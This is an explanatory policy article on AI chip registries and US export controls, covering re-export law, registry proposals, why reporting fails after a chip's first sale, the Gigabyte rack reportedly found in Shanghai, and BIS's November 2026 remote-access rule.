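# AI chip registries and re-exports: why tracking depends on foreign governments and intermediaries

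## What is an AI chip registry, and what counts as a re-export?

An AI chip registry records the current owner and location of each advanced AI chip by serial number, with a new entry each time a chip changes hands. Most interest in the idea comes from US export controls. The United States has restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China since October 2022, but the same chips have been sold lawfully to customers in many other countries, and some have then been shipped on to China. Researchers have proposed registries since at least 2023 as a way to detect these shipments. No government appears to run one as of early December 2026.

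AI chips are processors that do the vast amount of arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. Nvidia, a Californian company, designs most of them, including the A100 (2020) and the H100 (2022). In *AI chip smuggling into China*, a study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Grunewald and Aird (2023) assumed a retail price of $35,000 for an H100 and noted that a leading AI company already had tens of thousands of such chips.

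The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that controls exports of civilian goods with military uses, set its chip limits by performance. Its rules of 7 October 2022 stopped exports to China of chips that roughly matched or beat the A100 in computing speed and in how fast they exchange data with one another. *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the wider plan as a sequence in which the US first cut off the chips that frontier AI needs, then the machines and software used to make them, then the components of those machines. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* changed how officials judge applications to sell certain chips to China. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, by December Nvidia had nonetheless stopped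 selling the H200, the strongest chip it could ship there under licence.

### From a Taiwanese factory to a data centre

Nvidia designs the H100 chip but has no factory to make it. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) fabricates the chip in Taiwan on a wafer, a silicon disc that holds many copies. A packaging plant then cuts up the wafer and mounts each chip on a base with its memory. TSMC does much of this packaging in Taiwan, and specialist assembly and test companies elsewhere in Asia do some of the rest.

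The finished chip then goes to a server maker. Supermicro, another Californian company, sells a machine that holds eight H100s, and Taiwanese contract manufacturers build many similar ones in Taiwan, Mexico and other countries. Large customers buy directly from Nvidia or the server maker. Smaller ones usually buy through a distributor, a wholesaler that may be in a different country from both the factory and the customer.

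Even when a chip is in a data centre, it can be hard to say whose it is. OpenAI, for example, had exclusive use of thousands of Nvidia chips that Microsoft housed, managed and probably owned, according to Grunewald and Aird. Many AI companies that own their chips keep them in a building run by someone else. By the time a chip is in use, it may have passed through four or five companies in three countries, and it may never have been in the United States.

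### What US law calls each move

The legal definitions of *export* and *re-export* are in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, an *export* is a shipment out of the United States, such as when a server maker in California sends a machine with eight H100s to a distributor in the Netherlands.

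A *re-export* (spelled "reexport" in the regulations) is a shipment of an EAR-covered item from one foreign country to another. The Dutch distributor re-exports the machine by selling it to a cloud company in Brazil. The EAR apply to US-origin goods wherever they are and to certain foreign-made goods that derive from US technology, so they can still apply to the machine in Brazil. They can also apply to a chip shipped directly from Taiwan to the Netherlands. That chip's first commercial shipment is then a re-export, even though the chip was never exported from the United States.

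The distinction between an export and a re-export can cost sellers money. According to Compute Law Blog's summary of the January 2026 rule, BIS considers applications to export chips of roughly the H200's class from the United States to China case by case, but presumes that it will refuse a re-export of the same chip. *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, a note by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, explains that a seller therefore has to bring foreign-made chips into the United States, and pay a 25 per cent duty on them, before it can send them to China under such a licence.

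An *in-country transfer* is a change of end user or end use within one foreign country. The *end user* is the party that ultimately operates the chip, rather than one that buys it to resell. If the Brazilian cloud company sells its machine to a bank in São Paulo that runs it in-house, the sale is an in-country transfer and the bank is the new end user.

*Transit* has a narrow legal meaning and a broader everyday one. When the crate from California changes planes in Ireland on its way to the Netherlands, the shipment is an export to the Netherlands under the EAR, and the stop doesn't count. People who write about smuggling also use "transit country" for a place where a first buyer takes delivery before the chips move on to a restricted destination. A registry has to deal with this broader kind of transit, because the paperwork for the first sale may be accurate even if the chips are later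 diverted.

*Diversion* is delivery to a user, use or country that the authorities have not authorised. The Brazilian company would divert the machine by shipping it to Shenzhen without a licence. Diversion can also happen within one country. Grunewald and Aird mention a 2022 analysis which found that Chinese military units had US-designed AI chips at a time when other buyers in China could still import them. The chips had moved from a permitted user to a forbidden one.

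Some events that would matter to a registry fit none of these terms. If the São Paulo bank moves its server to another building, the end user and country stay the same, but any record of the chip's location is now wrong. A Chinese company can also use a chip without anyone moving it, by renting computing power in a foreign data centre, as some firms do, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. A registry of owners and addresses could be entirely accurate without showing who was renting.

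### What the proposals would record

A basic registry entry lists a chip's serial number, owner, location and date of last transfer. Grunewald and Aird would add the chip's model and end user, and would accept a more secure device identifier in place of the serial number. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers a high-performance AI chip, or a computer that contains one, would send these details to BIS. Officials would collect them in a database or, they suggest, even a spreadsheet. The main users would be BIS analysts and the officers who visit buyers abroad, who would know before a visit how many chips of each model they should find, and the chips' identifiers.

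The scheme depends on random checks. BIS would periodically draw chips from the registry and either send someone to inspect them or tell the owners to mail them in at short notice. Fairly small samples should be enough. If *d* of *N* registered chips are missing, the chance that a random sample of *n* chips contains none of the missing ones is about (1 − *d*/*N*)ⁿ. With a million chips abroad and 10,000 missing, that is 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 10 per cent at about 230 chips. Grunewald and Aird say 90 per cent confidence requires 500 chips, or 4,600 if the stock grows to ten million. By this simple formula, those samples would give about 99 per cent confidence, so they look larger than necessary.

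The formula assumes that the missing chips are in the registry and that someone can go and check. An unregistered chip can never be selected for inspection, so it matters where the record begins. Grunewald and Aird's registry starts when a chip leaves the United States or moves between foreign parties. They also cite Chinese vendors who told Reuters that they had picked up surplus stock after Nvidia shipped large quantities to big American firms. A smuggler who buys chips in the United States and files nothing would leave no entry to check.

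The design in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) would close that gap by tracking chips from the factory. Its goal was more ambitious than export enforcement. It was meant to let governments, including rivals, verify that nobody was breaking agreed rules on training large AI models, and for that they would need to know that no country held a secret stockpile of chips. Monitors would count chips at the fabrication plants. At the time, fewer than two dozen plants in the world could make chips at the 14-nanometre level or finer. Monitors would then follow the wafers through cutting and packaging, where the plants are more scattered, and the last holder would be responsible for anything that disappeared. Each chip's unique ID would then go into a directory under its owner's name, and the entry would be updated if the chip was resold or broke. Random sampling would test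 the directory's accuracy here too. Shavit thought this was too much for a single government and proposed an international consortium, modelled on the inspections that the International Atomic Energy Agency carries out for its members.

Deciding who may read a registry is harder when many governments share it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) lists an international AI chip registry among the options for governing AI through hardware, and describes the risks. Cloud companies disclose little about where their large data centres are and how much computing hardware they hold, and military sites are even more sensitive. A central list would attract spies and commercial rivals. An owner worried about this has a legitimate reason to resist reporting, so a failure to report is weak evidence of smuggling.

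### Registering a chip and reporting its transfers

*Evaluating an AI Chip Registration Policy* (Cheng, April 2024), published by the research group Convergence Analysis, describes two separate duties. Under manufacturer registration, the company that first sells a chip would have to enter it in the registry. Under transfer reporting, each later holder would have to report when it passes the chip on.

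Registration looks manageable because the US government could work with just two or three American firms. The "manufacturers" here are the companies that design and sell the chips, since TSMC does the manufacturing. Nvidia and AMD, its main American competitor, held more than 95 per cent of the market when Cheng wrote, and most other designers rented out time on their chips instead of selling them. If the cloud companies began to sell their own chips in quantity, the government would have to work with more firms, but they would still be few, large and based in the United States.

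Transfer reporting involves an unknown number of parties, most of them abroad: distributors, server assemblers, cloud firms, their customers, and second-hand buyers. Cheng found American precedents for making US organisations report transfers of sensitive goods, but none for enforcing that duty on transfers between two foreign organisations. He thought the US government could enforce it by claiming jurisdiction over more foreign-made products and threatening to cut off anyone who refused to report, and he expected allies to object.

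The cost estimates also fit registration better. Grunewald and Aird estimate that each exporting company would need about one full-time employee, because large vendors already run software that tracks the sale and distribution of each product. That is plausible for Nvidia or Supermicro, but it would be a serious burden for a wholesaler with six staff. They estimate that the registry and inspections would cost the government $10 million to $12 million a year, and they concede that without inspections a reseller would have no reason to report beyond a wish to obey US law.

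Cheng predicted that a registry would quickly reduce smuggling. No one has tested this, and the case for it is much stronger if the duties to register chips and to report resales both work. With registration alone, officials would know how many chips exist and who bought them first, but they would learn of a resale only if the buyer chose to report it.

### What exists in late 2026

Nvidia and the server makers have records of their own sales of advanced AI chips, but there is no government record of where the chips go after those sales. Dorsey (2026) therefore overstates the problem in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a Heritage Foundation commentary, by claiming that "we have no idea where they go".

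The closest thing to a registry in American law covers the manufacturing end of the supply chain. In January 2025, BIS (2025) issued a rule on the factories and packaging firms that handle advanced chips. Fabricators that make such chips for authorised designers must report to BIS every quarter, and the first reports were due on 31 May 2025, according to PolicyRisk's *Government Makes Computer Chip Exports Even More Bureaucratic Nightmare*. The requirement was still in the regulations in August 2026, according to BIS's *Special Reporting and Notification*. These reports could supply a registry's first entries, but the requirement does not apply to the Dutch distributor or the bank in São Paulo.

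Proposals to go further have continued. In a February 2024 comment, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, urged BIS to adopt a registry with random inspections (CNAS, 2024). In June 2025, researchers called for a notification requirement for exports of advanced AI chips, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs New AI Chip Notification Requirement, Whistleblower Program, Researchers Say* (2025). Cheng had expected the executive branch to take up registration before Congress did. The Chip Security Act, a bill, is so far the measure closest to becoming law.

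The bill has changed considerably. The August 2025 text (House Rules Committee, 2025) would have required sellers to equip chips for location verification, a technical check of roughly where a chip is, before any export, re-export or in-country transfer. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's March 2026 version also allows other methods, such as periodic audits or inventories at the end user's site, according to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a post by a blogger who quotes the text but disclaims any legal expertise (Rehman, 2026). A June 2026 version (House Rules Committee, 2026) opens with an assessment of which mechanisms would work.

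Reuters reported in early December that the bill would require chipmakers to track their chips and alert the government if they suspected that any had reached a prohibited user. Officials would get warnings about particular chips rather than a standing list of owners. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the bill, wants each chip "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to", which is much easier to establish than who owns it. Eastland reported that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence act, but both chambers still had to pass it. In the same week, Nvidia said it would require certain cloud companies outside the United States to use its own tracking technology, so Nvidia may hold the first working record of where some of these chips are.

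## Why does a registry lose track of chips after the first sale?

A registry is likely to be right about a chip's first sale, because the seller is a large company that records the sale anyway. After that, each update depends on whoever sells or buys the chip next. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which proposes a registry for the United States and its allies, describes the companies in the supply chain as "fully capable of tracking and reporting these transfers". They probably are, since even a small wholesaler can fill in a form, but the buyer and seller both want to hide the transfers that a registry most needs to record.

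### Who knows about each transfer

The machine with eight H100s passed from a Californian server maker to a Dutch distributor, then to a Brazilian cloud company, and then to a bank in São Paulo. Each transfer is harder for the US government to see than the one before.

The server maker has an invoice, a shipping record and usually a warranty entry for the sale to the Netherlands, and US customs has an export declaration. BIS can inspect the maker's books without asking another government. The maker would gain little by hiding a sale that already appears in its accounts, but it might gain by not asking what the buyer plans to do with the machine. CAIS Action Fund, a campaign group that supports the Chip Security Act, quotes the White House adviser David Sacks saying that companies "turn a blind eye" to smuggling because "it's profitable". A company that did this could still report its own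 sale accurately.

The server maker may never hear about the sale from the Netherlands to Brazil. Daniel Gerkin, a partner at the law firm Kirkland & Ellis, told Reuters in 2024 that Nvidia's chips could have reached China without the manufacturer's knowledge because parts of the supply chain are hard to see into, according to Investor.bg's *Китай се е сдобил с наскоро ограничените за внос в страната чипове*. Dutch and Brazilian customs officers would have paperwork for the shipment, but BIS would see it only if those governments shared it. The distributor has commercial reasons not to report the sale. Its customer list is valuable, reporting takes time, and if it has doubts about the buyer, it could lose the sale by reporting them.

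When the cloud company sells the machine to the bank, the machine doesn't cross a border, so there may be no customs record. The buyer, the seller, and the people who move and install the machine know about the sale. A Brazilian official could visit the bank to check for the machine if Brazil had given its officials that job.

Suppose the cloud company ships the machine to Shenzhen instead. If it reported the transfer, it would be confessing to a violation. The Chinese buyer has less to fear, since buying and selling these chips is not illegal in China, according to Investor.bg, but it has no reason to help an American registry. Employees are the most likely to report the transfer. Export Compliance Daily reported that the June 2025 proposal for a notification requirement also called for regular audits of distributors' sales data and anonymous channels for staff to report smuggling.

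Erich Grunewald, who co-wrote both that proposal and the 2023 registry design, told Transformer that smuggling usually involves a shell company or distributor re-exporting the chips (*Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*). So the sale that matters most tends to come after the last one the American seller can see. A shell company may also have closed by the time anyone asks it about the chips.

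Some proposals would rely on these reports even more heavily. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) would require licences for sales of high-end AI chips, but might exempt companies with a strong compliance record if they notified the authorities of every resale or relocation. It also gives the example of a facility in Singapore that obtains chips under a valid licence and then reroutes them. If that facility were exempt, the authorities would be relying on it to report its own rerouting.

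### Four ways the record can fail

The simplest failure is that nobody reports the resale. The registry still lists the Dutch distributor as the owner, so an official reading it can't tell the resold machine from one that never left the distributor's warehouse.

A false report is more dangerous, because it gives officials a reason to stop looking. The holder might invent a buyer or claim that a working server has broken down. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes verifying the disposal of any chip that its owner says no longer works, so that the owner can't quietly resell it. The holder might also misdescribe the goods. Bloomberg found a possible example in trade records for May 2025, when Shanghai Kezhan received an $11 million air shipment from Malaysia. The customs document described the goods as "storage chassis", the housing for a storage server, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia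 Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, which carried the Bloomberg report. The price was $264,108 a unit, too high for a chassis but in the range for a server with Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100. The mismatch is suspicious but not conclusive, because the same document carried the product code for computing servers, which someone trying to hide them would probably have changed.

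Better database security would not stop a registry from losing track of chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a central, tamper-resistant database of serial numbers, past owners, declared uses and transfers. Entries in it would be hard to change or remove later, including any lies recorded at the start.

Even a true report is of limited use if nobody verifies it. The Dutch distributor may report its sale to Brazil honestly, but without verification, officials have no more reason to believe that report than a false one. The entry also describes only the day of the sale, so officials would need another check six months later to know whether the machine was still in Brazil.

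Such checks are scarce. *Report evaluating an AI chip registration policy*, a post about Cheng's study, described BIS in 2024 as "severely underfunded" and doubted that it could enforce registration without more resources. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), considers a cheaper method, in which auditors would pick chips at random and trace each one through contracts, bills of lading, transport logs and the records of the data centre that received it. The report rules out tracing every chip this way because the paper trails run through too many intermediaries and jurisdictions, and because liability is hard to establish once third parties resell the chips. Unlike inspections, paper checks show only whether the documents agree with one another, which a colluding seller and buyer can ensure. According to IAPS, on-site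 inspections are effective but take a lot of labour, and there is no system yet for accrediting outside auditors who could share the work.

The record can also mislead when every report is true and verified, because some important changes aren't transfers. If a Chinese investor bought the Brazilian cloud company, the machine would keep the same serial number, legal owner and address, but a different party would control it. Gigabyte, a Taiwanese company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips, says that since early 2026 it has used a system that shows three to four layers of a customer's shareholders, according to *伺服器遭轉賣上海* on 聯合新聞網, the website of Taiwan's United Daily News. That helps before a sale, but to keep a registry accurate, someone would have to repeat the search for as long as the chips were worth controlling.

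These searches can also fail to confirm who owns a company. A Chinese company-data service lists a Japanese firm, NeXPower Japan, as the ultimate owner of 83.3 per cent of Shanghai Kezhan. Bloomberg's reporters visited the registered Tokyo address of the only company with that name. The staff would not confirm that it was NeXPower's office, and shut the door when asked about Shanghai Kezhan.

A registry can also lose track of chips when an owner splits up a server. Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, for example, is a rack that contains 72 AI chips and has its own serial number. If the registry lists only the rack, an owner can sell some of the chips inside and leave the entry unchanged. Grunewald and Aird's design avoids this by listing every chip, but inspectors then have to check more than the rack's label.

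### How reporting rates mislead

As a made-up example, suppose holders report 90 per cent of transfers, each independently of the others. The registry would then have a complete trail for 90 per cent of chips after one transfer, 81 per cent (0.9²) after two, and about 73 per cent (0.9³) after three. Of 10,000 chips that had changed hands three times, about 2,700 would have a gap in their history. To keep complete trails for 95 per cent of those chips, holders would have to report more than 98 per cent of transfers.

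Officials can locate a chip again after a missed report. If the Dutch distributor reports nothing but the Brazilian cloud company registers the machine on arrival, they learn both where it is and that the distributor failed to report. A registry that accepted such late entries would list the right current owner for 90 per cent of chips, even though only 73 per cent would have complete histories.

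The registry could also require both the seller and the buyer to report each transfer. If each independently forgot one time in ten, both would forget only one time in a hundred, and about 97 per cent of chips would have a complete trail after three transfers. Double reporting would work well against carelessness, and it would also expose a dishonest buyer who had an honest supplier. It would do much less against smuggling between willing partners, because both would deliberately leave the transfer unreported.

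Diverters can choose their route, so they will look for one where reports are rare. All of these figures leave that out, because they assume that reports go missing at random. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there are 100,000 chips abroad. Resellers handle 95,000 of them in countries where officials compare reports with customs records, and every transfer there ends up in the registry. The other 5,000 pass through a country where no one reports transfers or checks for them. The registry covers 95 per cent of the chips, but it would miss any that were diverted through that country.

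Now suppose diverters want to move 2,000 chips to a forbidden buyer. If they picked their routes at random, 1,900 of those chips would pass through the countries with good records. But they have good reason to use the country that doesn't report, so suppose 1,800 go through it and a few careless smugglers send the other 200 through countries with good records. The registry then covers only 10 per cent of the diverted chips, even though it still covers 95 per cent of all chips.

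In the same example, inspectors would be most useful in the silent country. If they checked 500 chips chosen at random from all 100,000, they would expect to find about ten missing, nine of them in that country. If they made all 500 checks there, they would expect to find 180 missing. If its government refused to let them in, and they could check only the chips in the original sample that were elsewhere, they would expect to find just one missing and might conclude that there was hardly any smuggling. Even if the country let them in, diverters could move to another with equally poor reporting, so one season's results would be a poor guide to where chips go missing in the next.

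### The rack in the loan documents

A good record of a chip's first sale may reveal little about later sales. In one case, Bloomberg reported on 27 November 2026 that a Chinese company, Shanghai Shuoyao, had offered a GB300 NVL72 rack as collateral for a loan of 96 million yuan from Shanghai Innovation Bank. The rack has 72 AI chips from Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, and shipping them to China requires a US licence. The loan documents, which went to Chinese regulators that month, gave the rack's serial number. Bloomberg reported that the rack was in a Shanghai data centre with ties to the founder of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud firm that the US government had just blacklisted and that denies wrongdoing.

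Bloomberg's reporters entered the serial number in a public warranty database, which showed that Gigabyte had made the product and that its model name matched a GB300 NVL72. The database did not name the buyer. The reporters sent Gigabyte the serial number and asked who had bought the rack and when, but the company declined to answer, citing its policy.

Two days later, on the evening of 29 November, Gigabyte told investors in a notice that the serial number belonged to a sample unit it had shipped to a customer in Malaysia at the end of 2025, after obtaining an export permit. At a press conference the next morning, its spokesman, Vincent Liu, said that the equipment should not have ended up in Shanghai and that the company did not know how it had got there, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*.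 He would not name the customer. Gigabyte believed it had since sent the same customer more small shipments. It said it would stop supplying the customer if the customer had broken their agreement, which included a written promise not to divert the servers.

The rack may not have been in Shanghai. Bloomberg's evidence came from documents, and none of the reports describes anyone seeing the machine. United Daily News reported that Liu said a serial number in Shanghai does not prove that the rack is there, and that Liu raised the possibility of forgery. The caution is fair, because a borrower could copy a real serial number onto the papers for a rack it did not have. But Gigabyte also had an obvious interest in casting doubt on the story, and the bank had lent 96 million yuan against the equipment. Gigabyte said it was comparing its internal records with customs documents and had asked the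 customer to prove where the rack had gone, according to 黃 (2026), in *自家AI伺服器遭爆流入中國、盤中挫逾半根停板！ 技嘉急澄清：合法出口馬來西亞*. One of its chief executives promised to publish the findings, according to People News' *技嘉AI風暴1》輝達AI伺服器從大馬流入中國*.

The reporters and Gigabyte had traced the rack backwards, from a serial number in a document to the maker and then to the maker's first customer. This can be quick, because it takes only a legible number and one company with good records. Two days after Bloomberg published its report, Gigabyte disclosed that the first customer was in Malaysia. Tracing a rack forwards from the first customer requires a truthful answer from every holder, any one of whom can end the search. The Malaysian customer could say where it had sent the rack, but Gigabyte had no firm answer from it by the time of the press conference. Shanghai Shuoyao, which could say who had supplied the rack,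 had not replied to any of Bloomberg's questions that year.

If a registry had recorded the first sale, BIS could have looked up the Malaysian customer's name on 27 November instead of waiting for Gigabyte. But the entry would probably have shown the rack in Malaysia for the previous eleven months, unless the customer or a later holder had reported a transfer. A random inspection was also unlikely to catch this. A sample of 500 chips can show that smuggling is happening, but with a million registered chips abroad, it would have less than a 4 per cent chance of including any of the 72 in this rack.

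The backward trace also began by luck, and was possible only because a borrower had needed a loan, the lender had filed documents that included a serial number, and a journalist had read them. The filings cover only equipment that companies had pledged as collateral, and much of that equipment can't be traced this way. For example, Shanghai Kezhan had disclosed 32 servers with H200 chips at the same site, under model names with a Gigabyte prefix. Its documents gave no serial numbers, so The Straits Times described these servers as "harder to trace".

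People in the supply chain thought that tracking the rack after its sale was someone else's job. One person in the server industry told United Daily News that it was unrealistic to expect manufacturers to track racks they had sold, and that governments should do it. Others in the supply chain said that Nvidia was best placed to track them, because it has the final say on which customers may buy. Malaysia's government was best placed to check on the first customer in person, but it was still seeking information about buyers from Nvidia, an American company. On the day of Gigabyte's press conference, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, urged Nvidia to name its Malaysian buyers and share its records on them, so that officials could monitor how they used the chips and prevent unauthorised re-exports, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia*.

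## What can the United States require of re-exporters abroad?

Anyone who sent the Gigabyte rack on from Malaysia to Shanghai needed a licence from BIS, even if nobody involved was American and the rack had never been in the United States. US law limits which AI chips foreign companies may re-export and to whom, and since November 2026 some have also had to report their re-exports. Checking whether companies comply is much harder than imposing these requirements.

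### How a foreign-made chip comes under US law

US-origin goods stay under the EAR wherever they go. But most AI chips come from factories in Taiwan, and BIS covers these through the *foreign direct product rule*. Under this rule, a foreign-made product falls under the EAR if it is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or of a plant that relies on certain US equipment. The product need not contain American parts or pass through the United States, as Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains. An H100 meets the test because Nvidia designs it in California and TSMC uses American tools to make it.

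The rule has several versions, each with its own list of products and destinations. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) describes the version for AI chips that took effect in November 2023. BIS already required a licence to send these chips to China, and this version added several dozen other countries. It also required a licence for any destination if the buyer or its ultimate parent was headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. It did not cover a Taiwanese-made chip sent to a Dutch-owned company in the Netherlands. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025, extended coverage to all destinations.

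According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a covered chip remains subject to the EAR inside a foreign-made board or server, even though the EAR normally exempt foreign-made goods if controlled American content is only a small share of their value.

Whether the sale of a chip covered by the EAR needs a licence depends on the type of chip, the destination, the user and the use. Under the rules BIS was enforcing before November 2026, the Dutch distributor needed no licence to sell its machine with eight H100s to a Brazilian-owned cloud company in Brazil. The cloud company would have needed one to send the machine to Shenzhen.

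### Chinese-owned buyers outside China

The distributor would also have needed a licence if the cloud company in Brazil had a Chinese parent company. For about a year, though, many sellers had reason to doubt that this was still the law. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. Parts of that rule had restated older requirements, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says it was unclear afterwards which of those requirements still applied.

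BIS responded in May 2026 with guidance that the 2023 licence requirement had been in force all along, including for Chinese companies' subsidiaries in places like Malaysia. *The U.S. is closing a loophole* (Tolomia, 2026) cites a Reuters story that an unsigned paper had circulated in Washington before the guidance, warning that "the floodgates have quietly opened". One unnamed person in the chip supply chain estimated to Reuters that hundreds of thousands of chips had gone through the gap, but there is no official count to compare this with.

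Nvidia said the guidance changed nothing for it because the Commerce Department had already told it about the requirement in a letter. That letter may not have reached the server makers and distributors who resell Nvidia's chips. The guidance let data centres keep using, storing and servicing any chips they had acquired through the gap.

A registry would have exposed these sales only if it had recorded who owned the buyer, because an entry with a Malaysian company's name and a Malaysian address would have looked ordinary.

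### Licences for five countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within one of those countries. BIS chose the five because it considered the risk of diversion there unacceptable, and the Commerce Secretary can add others. A 2025 draft named only Malaysia and Thailand, according to the Bangkok Post's *US plans AI chip curbs on Malaysia, Thailand over China concerns*.

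Both of the lawful resales in the Brazilian example now need permission. The Dutch distributor has to apply before it ships the machine to the cloud company. The cloud company has to apply before it sells the machine to the bank in São Paulo, even though the machine doesn't cross a border in that sale. BIS reviews each application individually and considers how effective the country's export controls are and how well its government works with BIS on enforcement, as the National Law Review notes. A Brazilian company's chance of getting chips therefore depends partly on what Brazilian officials do.

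No country licence is necessary if the end user or final consignee abroad has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. But whoever exports, re-exports or transfers the chips must report the transaction to BIS under a new section of the EAR, § 743.10. Reports are monthly and due on the first business day of the following month.

Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) lists what a report must contain. The report must name each party to the transaction and its role, and say where the parent companies are headquartered. It must also identify the ultimate parents of the consignee and end user, the final destination, and any end user other than the consignee. For each product, it must give the export-control classification, product name, stock-keeping number (a seller's code for a type of product), computing performance,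 quantity, and the date of each shipment or transfer.

The table below applies these requirements to the machine with eight H100s. It assumes that nobody in the first five rows has a Chinese parent company or Chinese cloud customers.

| Event | BIS licence | Monthly report under § 743.10 |
|---|---|---|
| The Dutch distributor sells the machine to a Dutch bank | No | No |
| The Dutch distributor sells it to the Brazilian cloud company | Yes | No |
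| The Dutch distributor sells it to a US bank's Brazilian subsidiary | No | Yes |
| The Brazilian cloud company sells it to the São Paulo bank | Yes | No |
| The São Paulo bank moves it to another building | No | No |
| Any of them sends it to Shenzhen | Yes | No |

### How far the reports fall short of a registry

The monthly reports contain much more than the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used to collect. For most items, its older special-reporting rules required little beyond the class of item and the number of units in each shipment. They also left out exports to members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate export controls. Under the new section, BIS will at least learn who owns the end user.

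But the law firms' lists of what a report must contain do not include serial numbers. The stock-keeping number identifies a product type, so identical racks would share it. Suppose a server maker had sold the Shanghai rack to an American-owned company in Malaysia and reported the sale under § 743.10. BIS would have known that one rack of that type had gone to that company on that date. To find the buyer from the serial number in the loan documents, it would still have had to ask the maker, as Bloomberg's reporters did.

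The reports also cover only transactions. Under § 743.10, a company doesn't have to confirm a year later that it still has all its chips, or report that it has lost some.

The largest shortfall is that the reports cover only American-owned users in five countries, who are probably among the least likely to smuggle chips to China. For locally owned users in the same countries, BIS will have licence applications, which reach officials before the chips move. But people who plan to divert chips can lie in an application, and many will not apply at all. In most other countries outside the older licence requirements, a sale between two local companies produces neither an application nor a report.

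### When a data centre changes its customers

The rule's main purpose was to stop Chinese companies from renting computing power that they could not lawfully buy. A new section, § 744.24, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre outside the United States if the supplier knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than a set amount of computing power to Chinese companies. The same limit applies to companies from Macau and the other countries under a US arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran.

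BIS sets the limit at 12 million units of "aggregate total processing performance". A chip's total processing performance is how many trillion operations it can do per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. BIS adds up the figures for all the chips the Chinese customers can access. An H100 can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its figure is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The limit is therefore about 758 H100s, or four GB300 racks, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

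That is a small part of a large data centre. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let exporters send a customer more than twice as much in a year without a licence, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the new threshold "notably low". An operator can't stay under it by splitting Chinese customers between data centres whose networks let them share work as one system, because BIS counts those data centres together.

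The requirement can also arise after delivery. If a data centre in Brazil opens with only Brazilian customers and later rents 800 H100s to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change of use as an in-country transfer, so the owner or operator needs a licence even though no chip has moved. This applies even if the operator had no part in importing the chips, and WilmerHale finds no exception for data centres that American companies run abroad. Suppliers must warn their customers about this when they deliver chips without a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

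Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies on a large scale have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue. The rule does not cover computing power that Chinese companies rent from data centres inside the United States, because nobody has exported those chips.

Suppliers also have to find out who their customers' customers are. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that a supplier must be able to show BIS what checks a foreign data centre makes, including whether it looks for Chinese owners behind its customers. A Singaporean customer can also be a concern if it trains models for a Chinese company. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes the supplier knew about a forbidden use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

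This is a useful way to get information that BIS would struggle to obtain by asking data centres directly. A data centre in Malaysia can ignore a request from BIS, but it has to satisfy its supplier if it wants more servers. The supplier has the most influence before delivery. Once the servers are running, it can only threaten to refuse the next order, and a data centre that has all the chips it needs can stop answering its questions.

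How much a supplier must do at that stage is less clear. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) describes a continuing duty to monitor, which may require a supplier to notify BIS if it learns of a change. Morrison Foerster describes a licence requirement that depends on what the supplier knows at the time of the transaction. On either reading, BIS will hear from operators who apply for licences, and from suppliers who claim an exemption for data centres whose Chinese customers run only systems that recommend products or content. It will not receive a general list of who rents which chips.

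### Would worldwide reporting need wider jurisdiction?

In 2024, Cheng argued that a worldwide duty to report chip transfers would require a "drastic expansion" of the foreign direct product rule. That was a fair reading of the law at the time. The version of the rule for AI chips would not have covered the sale of a Taiwanese-made chip to a Dutch-owned company for use in the Netherlands, or that company's later sale of the chip to a neighbour, so BIS would have had little basis for demanding a report.

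Most of that expansion has since happened. When BIS formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026, it kept the worldwide coverage of advanced chips. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) says BIS did this to keep jurisdiction over chips that companies build into foreign-made products. BIS could now extend reporting to many more transfers without claiming jurisdiction over more chips. It would need to widen § 743.10 to cover all users and countries, add serial numbers, and have far more staff to read the reports.

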